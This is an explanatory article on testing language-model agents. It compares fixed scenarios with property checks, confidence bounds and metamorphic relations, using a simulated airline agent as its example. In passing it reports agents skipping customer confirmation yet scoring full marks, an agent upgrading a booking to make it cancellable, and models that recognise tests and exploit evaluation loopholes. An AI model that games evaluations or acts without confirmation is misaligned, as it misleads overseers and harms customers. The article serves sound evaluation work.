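# Fixed scenario tests and general property checks for systems with learned or language-model components

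## What a fixed scenario and a general property each claim

A fixed scenario test, also called an example-based test, runs a program on an input the tester chose and compares the output with one the tester wrote down beforehand. A property is a statement that should hold for every valid input, and a property check looks for an input that breaks it. A fixed scenario test of a sorting program might run it on 3, 1, 2 and check that the output is 1, 2, 3. A property check would run it on hundreds of lists and check that each output is in ascending order.

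Programmers have used both methods on ordinary code for decades. They now also use them on systems with learned components, such as language models, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. When a language model can act through tools, which are functions it calls to look something up or change a record, people call the whole system an agent.

### An airline agent and two tests for it

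The customer-service agent in *$\tau$-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a convenient example. It works for a simulated airline whose database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Six of the agent's 13 tools write to the database. They book a trip, cancel one, change its flights, bags or passengers, or send a compensation certificate. A policy document specifies what the agent may do for whom. During a test, a second language model plays the customer, following a written instruction.

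The tools are plain Python, so the same call on the same database always has the same effect. Their code enforces some of the airline's rules, for instance by returning an error when a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. Other rules exist only as text in the policy and hold only as far as the language model follows them. The policy includes a warning to the agent that the cancellation tool does not check whether a booking qualifies.

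Reservation 4WQ150 in this database belongs to the user chen_jackson_3290. It is a business-class round trip from Dallas to Los Angeles, leaving on 22 May 2024, and the simulated clock stands at 15 May. Under the policy a business-class customer can always cancel a trip not yet flown. That is enough for a fixed scenario:

> Chen Jackson gives the user id, asks to cancel reservation 4WQ150 because of a change of plan, and says yes when the agent lists the details. The expected result is the database that a single cancellation of 4WQ150 would leave, with every other record unchanged.

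And here is a property for the same agent:

> The agent changes a reservation only at its owner's request.

The airline policy contains no such sentence, though it requires the agent to obtain the user id and an explicit yes before any change. The retail policy in the same benchmark comes closer, since it requires the agent to refuse any request that concerns another user. To use the property, a tester must first decide who the owner is, which writing only the scenario would not require. Reservation 4WQ150 lists Fatima Martin as the passenger, but Chen Jackson holds the account. If "owner" means the account holder, a request from Martin does not count as a request from the owner.

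### One input and every input

Let $x$ stand for an input, here the starting database together with a customer and what that customer wants. Let $f(x)$ stand for what the system does with it, and $P(x, f(x))$ for the statement that this was acceptable. The fixed scenario picks one input $x_0$ and asserts

$$P(x_0, f(x_0)).$$

A property has the form that Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give:

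$$\forall x \in X:\ \mathrm{pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x)).$$

In words, the system's behaviour is acceptable on every input $x$ in the input space $X$ that meets the precondition. The precondition selects the inputs for which the system is required to produce a correct result. For the airline, it could require that every reservation has exactly one account holder on file and that the system has identified the user it is serving. It should not require an honest customer, because that would exclude the inputs most likely to make the system break the rule. $P$ can be a different statement in each of the two formulas. In the airline scenario it concerns the final database, while in the property it concerns every change made during the run. A property that must stay true at each step of a run is called an invariant.

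Suppose another user in the database, mia_li_3668, has seen the code 4WQ150 on a friend's phone and asks the agent to cancel the trip, and the agent does. That run is a counterexample, so it refutes the property. Passed runs cannot prove the property, however many there are, because customers can write messages of any length in any order, and any list of runs leaves almost all of the possible inputs untested.

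At a NATO conference in 1969, Edsger Dijkstra said, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Alan Perlis disagreed, holding that much of a program's complexity is spurious and that a number of well-chosen test cases would exhaust the problem. *CbyC and unit testing*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, reproduces the exchange. Dijkstra repeated the remark in a longer and now famous form in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). It is too strong if taken literally, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, because testing every input in a finite set is a proof. But a finite set can be very large. Dijkstra's own example, quoted in Scenario Plus' *Classic Book Review*, was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Testing all $2^{54}$ possible inputs at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years.

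Perlis's position survives in everyday practice, because a tester who writes a scenario usually has something general in mind. David MacIver, who created the Python testing library Hypothesis, shows the gap between the scenario and the general claim in Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* (2019). His example is a test named for the general claim that a project accepts users up to its collaborator limit. The test adds three people, all with email addresses at the same domain, to a project whose limit is three. A failure would show that the general claim is false, but a pass adds very little support for it. MacIver's rewritten version lets the project name be any string and the collaborators any list of users with distinct email addresses, which makes clear which details matter.

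A test rewritten this way needs a generator, which produces the inputs. Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, made the approach practical with a Haskell library of about 300 lines. The programmer writes the property as a function that returns true or false, and the library calls it on 100 random inputs by default. In one of their examples, reversing two joined lists should give the second list reversed, followed by the first list reversed. This property passed all 100 tests. When they swapped the order by mistake, the library found a counterexample on the first try, the lists [2] and [-2, 1]. Checking a property on many generated inputs is called property-based testing.

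### The same input, different runs

Both formulas treat $f$ as a function, with one output for each input. This is accurate for a sorting routine but not for the airline agent, because a language model normally picks each next word partly at random, and a small difference early in a conversation can change the rest of it. A more accurate notation is $f(x, s)$, where $s$ stands for all the random choices made in one run. The trace of a run is the record of its messages, tool calls and changes of state.

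An agent that succeeds at a task in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row with probability $0.75^3$, or about 42%, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Yao and colleagues measured this effect by running GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, on the retail half of their benchmark. It completed about 61% of the tasks on a single attempt, but the chance that it completed a task eight times out of eight was only about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, that figure would have been about 2%, so the model was completing some tasks almost every time and others seldom. Models have improved greatly since then, but a tester still cannot tell from one pass whether the agent completes that task reliably or only occasionally.

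A fixed scenario therefore establishes less about the agent than about ordinary code. One run of the cancellation scenario on ordinary code settles $P(x_0, f(x_0))$ until somebody edits the program, but one run on the agent settles $P(x_0, f(x_0, s))$ only for a single $s$. The tester wants to claim that Chen Jackson can cancel 4WQ150 whatever random choices the system makes, so even a fixed scenario has become a small universal claim. Passes and failures also differ in their stakes. *AdaT$^2$* (2026) notes that a refund or cancellation made through a tool may be irreversible, and a customer who meets the one bad run in fifty gets no second attempt.

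Testers can remove the variation by replacing the model's replies with prepared ones, a technique called mocking. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines mocked replies with recorded traces to make agent tests repeatable. A test with mocked replies is useful for checking the code around the model, such as whether a cancellation command reaches the right tool with the right reservation code. It gives no evidence about what the real model would reply.

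### Deciding whether a run was acceptable

Testers call whatever evaluates $P$ the oracle. For the cancellation scenario, the oracle can be a few lines of code that compare two databases. It rightly ignores the agent's closing message, because an agent can announce a cancellation that it never made. The oracle for the property needs the trace, because it must establish who asked for what before each change.

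A run can pass a fixed scenario test and still fail a general property check. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a full score in their benchmark might be "necessary but not sufficient", since an agent could reach the right final state without asking the customer to confirm. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) later found two such runs in the benchmark's successor, $\tau^2$-bench, where the agent received full marks despite changing an address without first obtaining confirmation.

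A run in *Soteria* (2026) is harder to judge. The customer wanted to cancel two airline reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled both, again for full credit. *Soteria* counts two violations, the upgrade and the failure to check that the customer had not already flown. The upgrade is the more arguable of the two, because the 2024 airline policy allows cabin changes on any reservation and cancellation of any business-class booking. The full credit also suggests that the benchmark's designers expected the upgrade, since otherwise the final database should not have matched the expected one. *Soteria*'s total of 29 violations across 50 airline tasks, for an agent without guardrails, therefore depends in part on the interpretation of the policy used in its rules.

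Expected results can also be wrong. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the next version of the benchmark, $\tau^3$-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. For two tasks that depend on the same policy clause, it set opposite expected results, allowing a workaround in one and refusing it in the other.

A property check can give wrong results if its oracle misinterprets the words of the rule when turning them into code. The rule for the airline agent contains the word "request". *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) audited the labels on 300 recorded airline and retail runs and found that the original labelling counted a reservation as named only if the customer had given its exact six-character code. Customers usually describe the trip instead. By that standard, "please cancel my Los Angeles flights" is not a request, and the check would report a correct cancellation of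 4WQ150 as a violation. This is a false alarm, a reported failure that is not a fault of the system under test, and a badly encoded property can produce one on nearly every run.

For some programs, nobody can say what the right output is. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) give the example of finding the shortest path through a large network. Checking that a path exists is easy, but checking that no shorter one exists is as hard as the original problem. They proposed deriving new tests from old ones that had passed. If the links work in both directions, the shortest distance from $a$ to $c$ must equal the shortest distance from $c$ to $a$, so a program that returns two different numbers has a bug, whichever number is right. A rule that links the outputs for two or more related inputs in this way is called a metamorphic relation. For the airline agent, one such relation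 would be that Chen Jackson's request leads to the same final database however the customer phrases it. Agreement between two runs is weaker evidence than disagreement, since the agent might wrongly refuse both times.

### Three strengths of universal check

People say that they have "checked" a universal property when they have done any of three different things. The most common is to search for counterexamples among sampled inputs, as QuickCheck does. If 1,000 generated conversations with the airline agent contain no unauthorised change, the tester knows that the property held in those 1,000 runs. The property is stated "for all" conversations, but the evidence is a finite sample, just as it would be with 1,000 hand-written scenarios. A generator can produce combinations that no tester would have thought of, but whether it does depends on how it is written. Claessen and Hughes tested a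 function that inserts an element into an ordered list, got 100 passes, and then found that only 19 of the lists had more than one element. They warned that a programmer who does not look at the distribution of the test data risks "a false sense of security".

A sample of test inputs can support a statistical claim about untested inputs if it resembles what the system will meet in use. Claessen and Hughes mention commercial tools that match test data to a system's real workload, called its operational profile, so that testers can draw inferences about the time between failures. Such testing gives a bound on the failure rate. If an airline learned that at most one conversation in 1,000 leads to an unauthorised change, it could still face 1,000 such changes in a million conversations. The bound would also be of little use against a thief who has found a wording that works and uses it every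 time.

Only a proof, or a mechanism that blocks violations as they arise, covers every input. The airline could have the cancellation tool compare the account holder on file with the session's user id and refuse when they differ, regardless of what the language model had been persuaded to do. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) put this kind of check in front of the six writing tools in $\tau^2$-bench's airline and found no rule-breaking change in 100 runs. The guarantee depends on the rules being correct, however, and these rules, which a language model had compiled from the policy, were correct on 32 of 33 hand-written cases. Ownership is also the easier half of the property to check. Code cannot reliably determine from a conversation in ordinary language whether the owner asked for the change, so the airline would have to take the request out of the conversation,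 for example by having the customer press a button to confirm.

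## What a passed set of fixed scenarios shows

A fixed scenario can check for an exact result, which most properties cannot. For example, an agent that refuses every request never breaks the rule that it may change a reservation only at the owner's request. But it fails the cancellation scenario, because reservation 4WQ150 is still active when the run ends.

Scenarios can also cover situations that a random sample would probably miss. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 comes from a customer who has flown the first leg of a trip and wants to cancel the rest because the airline has dropped the return flight. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including such a customer, but a tester can write that scenario in a few minutes.

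Fixed scenarios are also the usual way to stop old faults from coming back. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, by engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services, describes how developers respond to a customer complaint. They copy the customer's messages from the trace into a scenario that fails in the same way, and change the system until the scenario passes. They then rerun it after every change to the prompt, tools, documents or model. If it fails, they have found a regression, something that worked before a change and no longer does, and they know exactly which messages trigger it.

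Some situations are hard to reach on demand because the model's replies may lead the conversation elsewhere. The BMW engineers avoid this problem by mocking only the model's opening replies. In one test of an assistant for drivers, prepared replies carry the conversation through a vehicle check. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres, and the test checks the trace for an appointment with the right reason. The engineers report that such tests are quick and cheap, but they base this on developers' impressions and give no measurements.

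A test that mocks every reply does not check the model's decisions. The software company Red Hat's July 2026 guide to testing agents gives the example of an update that passes every test with a mocked model, after which the agent runs a web search whenever somebody types "Hello". The code was correct, but the tests had replaced the model, which decided to search. Similarly, if a developer deleted the rule about other people's bookings from the airline's policy document, every test with prepared replies would still pass. Partial mocking leaves a smaller gap. It shows how the real model continues from a given point, but not whether the model would have reached that point.

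### From one input to its neighbours

Testers of ordinary software can't run every input, so they use a method called partition testing, in which they divide the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and run one or two from each. If a refund routine has one branch for business class and another for economy, one economy booking stands in for all the other economy bookings. This inference has some support because the same instructions run for every booking in the class, so a mistake in them will often show up whichever booking is tested.

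Even for ordinary code, the inference is weaker than it looks. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared partition testing with random sampling that ignores the classes and reported "the counterintuitive result that partitioning is of little value". For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 possible requests make the program fail. Two requests picked at random will expose a failure with probability $1 - 0.99^2$, or about 2%. Suppose instead that the 200 requests concerning another customer's booking form one class, the other 9,800 form a second, and the tester picks one request from each. If all 100 failures are in the small class, the chance of finding one is 50%. If they are all in the large class, it is about 1%, half the chance with random picking.

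Weyuker and Jeng (1991) showed in *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies* that partition testing can do better than random testing, worse, or equally well, depending on whether the division concentrates the failing inputs in a class that the tester samples heavily. Sampling each class in proportion to its size ensures that partition testing does no worse than random testing, but it gives up most of the possible gain. With 100 tests, two of them from the small class, the chance of finding a failure is 75% when all the failures lie in that class, against 63% for random testing. According to Ntafos (2001), in *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing*, proportional sampling became the focus of later research after early studies had found no significant advantage for partitioning. Dividing up the inputs also takes time that could go into more random tests, and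 *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* considers how much time the analysis can take before random testing is more efficient.

Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partitions are more valuable when failures are fairly likely and the tester draws the partitions narrowly around expected failures. They also found that partition testing, as usually practised, adds little confidence when the tests pass. Both findings fit fixed scenarios. A tester who suspects that the agent mishandles partly flown trips should write five scenarios about them. The tester will learn a good deal if one fails, but if all five pass, will have learned only about those five inputs.

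With a language model, the tester also loses the reason to expect similar behavior for all inputs in a class. The airline agent has no branch of code for cancellation requests. It runs the same calculation on every request, but each wording enters that calculation as a different sequence of numbers. Training makes it likely that similar requests get similar treatment, but doesn't guarantee it.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 309 requests for harmful help, had another model reword each one 25 times without any attempt at trickery, and estimated how likely several small open models were to comply. Rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ with the original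 wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording, which swapped in a few synonyms. A tester who ran only the original wording, even a thousand times, would almost certainly have seen no failures. Picking the worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the typical gap, and refusals of harmful requests may be unusually sensitive to wording.

A tester also cannot assume that a system will pass easy cases because it passed a hard one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of leading systems as "jagged", since they fail at some tasks that look simpler than others they complete.

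### How many failures a clean run allows

Passes can support a claim about untested inputs if chance selects the tests. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent fails in a conversation picked at random from those it will meet in use. If the tester picks $n$ such conversations independently, the chance that all of them pass is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

This chance shrinks as $p$ grows. Setting it to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

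$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$. If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, a clean run of $n$ tests would have less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call $3/n$ a 95% upper confidence bound. This does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. That probability would depend on what the tester believed beforehand.

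With 278 passes and no failures, the bound on the failure rate is about 1.07%. For an airline with 10,000 conversations a day, as many as 107 failures a day would therefore be consistent with the test result. An agent with a much lower failure rate, one conversation in 400, would still fail 25 times a day and would have an even chance of passing all 278 tests.

| Independent random tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at 10,000 conversations |
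|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 582 |
| 278 | 1.07% | 107 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

None of these figures apply to a suite of hand-picked scenarios. The derivation requires every test to be drawn independently and at random from the conversations that the agent will meet, and a tester who writes 278 scenarios has not sampled them this way. The true failure rate may be far below 1.07% if the scenarios are harder than everyday traffic, or far above it if the tester overlooked a common kind of request. The calculation cannot show which is the case because it does not account for how the tester chose the scenarios.

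Related scenarios weaken the bound even when the selection is random. Suppose a tester picks 28 real conversations at random and writes about ten variants of each, for a total of 278 scenarios. If the variants of a conversation tend to pass or fail together, the suite contains little more information than 28 tests, for which the bound is about 10%. The bound also covers only failures that the oracle can recognise. An oracle that compares final databases gives no bound on how often the agent skips the confirmation.

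A failure is informative even if none of these conditions hold, and practitioners seem to treat test scores this way. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used AI benchmarks, or decided against them, in research, product development or policy. They found that a low score could stop a deployment, even though a high score did not guarantee one.

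### When failures must be very rare

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous fleet's death rate is no higher, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

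That figure assumes a perfect record. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes much longer, because the precision depends on how many deaths the fleet has had. At 95% confidence, the estimate requires $(1.96/0.2)^2$, or about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The same 100 cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

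Google's fleet had driven itself about 1.3 million miles by then. By March 2026, its successor, Waymo, had passed 220 million miles without a human driver and was adding more than four million a week (EVwire, 2026). That total is comparable to the 275 million miles in the calculation, but Waymo accumulated it by carrying passengers, and the test was meant to come before that. Measuring the rate of more common failures takes far fewer miles. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo reported 94% fewer airbag-deployment crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, both statistically significant differences.

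The amount of testing required becomes impractical in aviation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement for flight control, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about $10^{10}$ hours before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure, and a single failure gives only a poor estimate of the rate.

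Their paper also addresses the objection that testers fix the faults they find and could project the improvement forward. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. But each remaining fault takes longer to find as the program improves. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years.

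Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. Their flight controller handles ten inputs a second. A system that receives one input a month, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing. They thought such systems were unusual among real-time software, but a customer-service agent is somewhat similar, since a real conversation takes minutes and testers can simulate thousands at once. If the airline wanted to show that its agent makes at most one unauthorised change a year, at 10,000 conversations a day, it would need about 11 million clean conversations. Simulating that many would be expensive but possible, and making the simulated customers resemble the real ones would be harder.

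Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers should not entirely give up quantifying software reliability. He showed that they can do it in at least one meaningful case, but accepted that it is unlikely to be practical in every case.

### Running the same scenario again

A language model's random choices during a run add a second layer of sampling. If the agent fails on an input 10% of the time, the probability that it passes five runs in a row is $0.9^5$, or 59%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure, the tester needs 29 runs. If the agent fails in one run out of 50, the tester needs 149 runs.

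Running a hand-picked scenario repeatedly lets the tester bound its failure rate. The tester chose the input, but the model samples its output afresh in every run, so the runs are independent and the bound of $3/n$ applies to that one input. If Chen Jackson's cancellation succeeds in all 300 runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, provided that the simulated customer also behaves as a real one would. This bound does not cover a customer who phrases the request differently.

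Testing new inputs usually reveals more about an agent's overall failure rate than spending the same number of runs on repeats. Suppose the agent always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the others. Running 280 randomly chosen inputs once each has a 94% chance of exposing a failure. Running 28 inputs ten times each has only a 25% chance, because the repeats add no information. If the agent instead fails on every input with the same 1% probability, the two plans are equally good. Real agents fall between these two cases, so repetition never beats new inputs for this purpose. Repetition is worthwhile when one scenario matters so much that the tester needs to know how reliably the agent handles it.

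Many teams accept some failures and set a threshold. The scheme that Red Hat recommends runs each query eight times by default and compares the share of correct tool choices with a target such as 85%, which seven correct runs would meet. The result is rather noisy with so few runs. An agent that chooses the right tool 90% of the time will miss the threshold in about 19% of tests, and one that does so 70% of the time will meet it in about 26%. Allowing one failure in eight may be tolerable when the failure is a wrong web search, but a single run that wrongly changes a stranger's booking should fail the test.

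Finding very rare failures takes many runs. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open models, first taking one reply per request in which the model always chose its most likely next word, and then sampling 10,000 replies per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the single reply and to 74% of them at least once in the 10,000. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate in the single reply but reached 64% in the 10,000, so the difference between the two models appeared only with repeated sampling.

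An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those false alarms alone would mark about 63% of requests as failures. Its false-alarm rate was probably lower, since only 18% of requests were marked as failures for another of the models, Olmo-3-7B. Even so, counting very rare failures requires an oracle with a false-alarm rate below the failure rate being measured.

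Sampling 10,000 replies to every request is slow, and Angell and colleagues found a way to need fewer. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, sampled from that version, and corrected for the alteration. If $p(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives reply $y$, $q(y)$ the probability that the unsafe version does, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ sampled replies is

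$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

Importance sampling estimates how often a model gives harmful replies by sampling from an unsafe version of it and weighting each harmful reply by how much less likely the original is to give it. A reply that the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely to give counts as a thousandth of a reply. The technique matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, which customers of most commercial models do not have, and the experiments covered single questions rather than long conversations with tool calls.

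### Tuning to the suite

The calculations above also assume that nobody used the tests to shape the system. Developers routinely do, often without thinking of it as cheating. For example, they run the suite, see three failures, rewrite the prompt and run it again.

Suppose the suite consists of 50 independent random conversations, so that passing all of them gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. The developers try 20 versions of the prompt, each of which fails 6% of the time, though on different conversations. Each version has about a 4.5% chance of passing all 50, so the chance that at least one does is about 60%. If one does, the developers will keep it and report a bound of 5.8%, even though it is no better than the other versions.

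If the developers only compare finished versions, they can correct for this by dividing the 5% by the 20 versions, which raises the bound to about 11%. They can't make such a correction once they have read the failed conversations and written instructions to deal with them, because nobody can count the versions they would have written if different conversations had failed. They then need conversations that played no part in the work, and they will need new ones again once they act on the results.

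The old scenarios are still useful. A scenario that began as a complaint exists so that developers will change the system until it passes. Its pass then shows that the complaint will not recur in that form, though it is no longer evidence about other conversations.

Training a model on the suite has a stronger effect than rewriting a prompt, because training can fit the model to the exact inputs and to any weakness in the scoring. Public test sets can also end up in training data by accident, so Hardy and colleagues recommend that organisations collect their own data and guard against contamination. Bengio and colleagues report that some models distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

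In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) checked their own work for this kind of damage. They trained language models that had a secret password in their instructions, and scored them by the probability that the first word of a reply would be the password. A model could lower that score by leaking the password later in the reply, so they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of their mid-sized models. The untrained model leaked the password in 388 replies, and in 170 of those it did so only after the first word, which the score did not measure. The trained models leaked it in none. The training had produced a real improvement, but the score alone could not have shown that. Schwarzer and Niekum advise checking trained models with measurements not used in training.

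### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A passed scenario can provide more information than the pass itself, because passed inputs can differ in how likely the model is to fail on them. For example, a model that fails on one input once in a thousand runs and on another once in a billion will almost certainly pass a single run of either. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such differences to predict failures in a deployment far larger than the test set.

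The method starts by estimating, for every test query, the probability $p$ that the model shows the unwanted behaviour. It converts each probability to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with $p$ and spreads out the very small values. The central assumption concerns the riskiest queries. If $S(\psi)$ is the fraction of queries that score above $\psi$, then at the top end $\log S(\psi)$ should follow a straight line, $a\psi + b$. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one query in $n$ will exceed is then the point where $S$ equals $1/n$:

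$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor, where $p$ is the failure probability of the worst query. If the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, that factor is two-thirds. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is then about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, and for the worst of 100,000 it is about 1.7%. A developer who had seen no failures could thus learn to expect one as the number of queries grew.

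Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least three orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%.

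Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be computed directly from the model. A smaller experiment instead sampled replies from one model and checked them for a telltale keyword, and its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The largest simulated deployments were 1,000 times the size of the test set, so applying the method to billions of queries assumes that the straight line continues well beyond the range anyone has checked.

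The method also requires test and deployment queries to come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ. They pointed out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Angell and colleagues used a related method and reported accurate forecasts of the worst case on unseen queries. However, they had randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, so for nearly every "unseen" query, the test set contained other rewordings of the same request.

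The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues did worse under harder conditions. Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. It was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude in one example, which they picked because its error was large.

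They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight further out and that the test set isn't missing a rare kind of input. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test set of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The ten highest test scores then describe only the common kinds of prompt. If an airline's test conversations all came from honest customers, the line could fit the scores perfectly without predicting how often a thief would succeed.

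## Writing properties and deciding whether an output meets them

A property can cover cases that a set of scenarios leaves out, but the tester first has to write it in a form that a program can evaluate. "The agent handles bookings properly" is too vague, so the tester has to break it into smaller statements and decide what each check will read. This may be a single tool call, the order of events in the trace, the database before and after a change, or the results of two runs side by side.

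### Rules about a single run

The simplest rules concern the format and arguments of a single tool call, and most of them come from the tool's definition. The airline's cancellation tool takes a reservation code, so every call to it must contain one. The policy adds limits, such as a maximum of five passengers per booking. A call that puts eight people on one reservation breaks that rule, whatever the customer said.

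The check has to read the tool call itself, because the agent's messages may look correct even when the call is wrong. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a run in SkyAssist, a simulated flight-booking service they built for testing. A customer asked for a flight without giving a departure airport. The agent correctly asked for the airport, but it also ran a search with that field missing, which the tool's definition does not allow.

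A call can pass every format check and still be wrong. For example, when the user mia_li_3668 persuades the agent to cancel Chen Jackson's trip, the call is well-formed and the code 4WQ150 is valid, but the trip belongs to someone else.

Order rules need the whole trace. The airline requires its agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit yes before charging a card or altering a booking. A tester might write this as "a yes comes before every change", which is too weak. If Chen Jackson says yes to an extra bag, and the agent adds the bag and then cancels the trip, a yes does come before both changes. A better version ties the yes to the change:

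> Before every call that changes the database, the agent lists the details of that change, and the customer agrees to them in reply.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write order rules as formulas that a program can evaluate on a trace. They use temporal logic, which adds operators such as G for "always" and F for "eventually". One of their examples is

$$\mathsf{G}(\mathrm{search} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathrm{cite}),$$

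which means that a citation must follow every search at some later point. A program can't decide this rule until the run ends, because the citation might still come. The confirmation rule looks backwards, so a program can decide it as soon as the agent makes the call. This matters to a tester who cuts conversations off after, say, 20 turns. A cut-off run can already have broken the confirmation rule, but it can't have broken "the agent tells the customer about every refund". Counting it as a failure of that second rule would be a false alarm.

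The same language can express a rule against invented facts, which requires every name, code or number in the agent's final answer to appear in some tool's output. An agent that promises Chen Jackson a $400 refund breaks this rule if no tool returned that figure, even if the agent correctly added two $200 refunds itself instead of using the airline's calculator tool.

State rules compare the database before and after a change. Let $D_k$ be the database after step $k$ of a run, and $u$ the user whom the system has identified. For every reservation $r$ that already existed, the ownership rule is

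$$D_k(r) \neq D_{k-1}(r) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{owner}(r) = u.$$

This rule covers only half of the property "the agent changes a reservation only at its owner's request", since it ignores whether anybody made a request. But it catches the cancellation by mia_li_3668 however she worded her message. It wouldn't catch her if she logged in with Chen Jackson's user id, because it assumes the identification is correct. Checking every step also catches a change that the agent later reversed, which a comparison of the initial and final databases would miss.

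Limits often need a state rule as well. The policy caps compensation for a cancelled flight at $100 per passenger. An agent that sends one passenger three $100 certificates stays within the cap on each call but exceeds it in total.

### Comparing two runs or two programs

Formally, a metamorphic relation has two parts, an input relation $R_i$ and an output relation $R_o$. It holds if, for all inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

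$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R_o(f(x_1), f(x_2)).$$

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes a procedure in which the tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input that satisfies $R_i$, runs the system on both, and reports a failure if the outputs do not satisfy $R_o$. The tester writes the relation once and can then use it to check any number of generated pairs.

For the airline, the source could be "Please cancel reservation 4WQ150, my plans have changed", and the follow-up "I won't be travelling after all, so please cancel 4WQ150". $R_i$ requires the same customer, the same starting database and two messages that ask for the same thing, and $R_o$ requires the same final database. If the agent cancels after one message and refuses after the other, the tester knows, even without having read the cancellation policy, that the agent has made a mistake.

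The transformation can change the meaning of the input. "Can I cancel 4WQ150?" looks like a paraphrase of a request to cancel, but it asks whether cancelling is possible, so an agent that answers without cancelling anything is correct. Terragni's group manually checked 937 violations that their tool LLMorph had reported on language tasks, and only about 62% were real faults.

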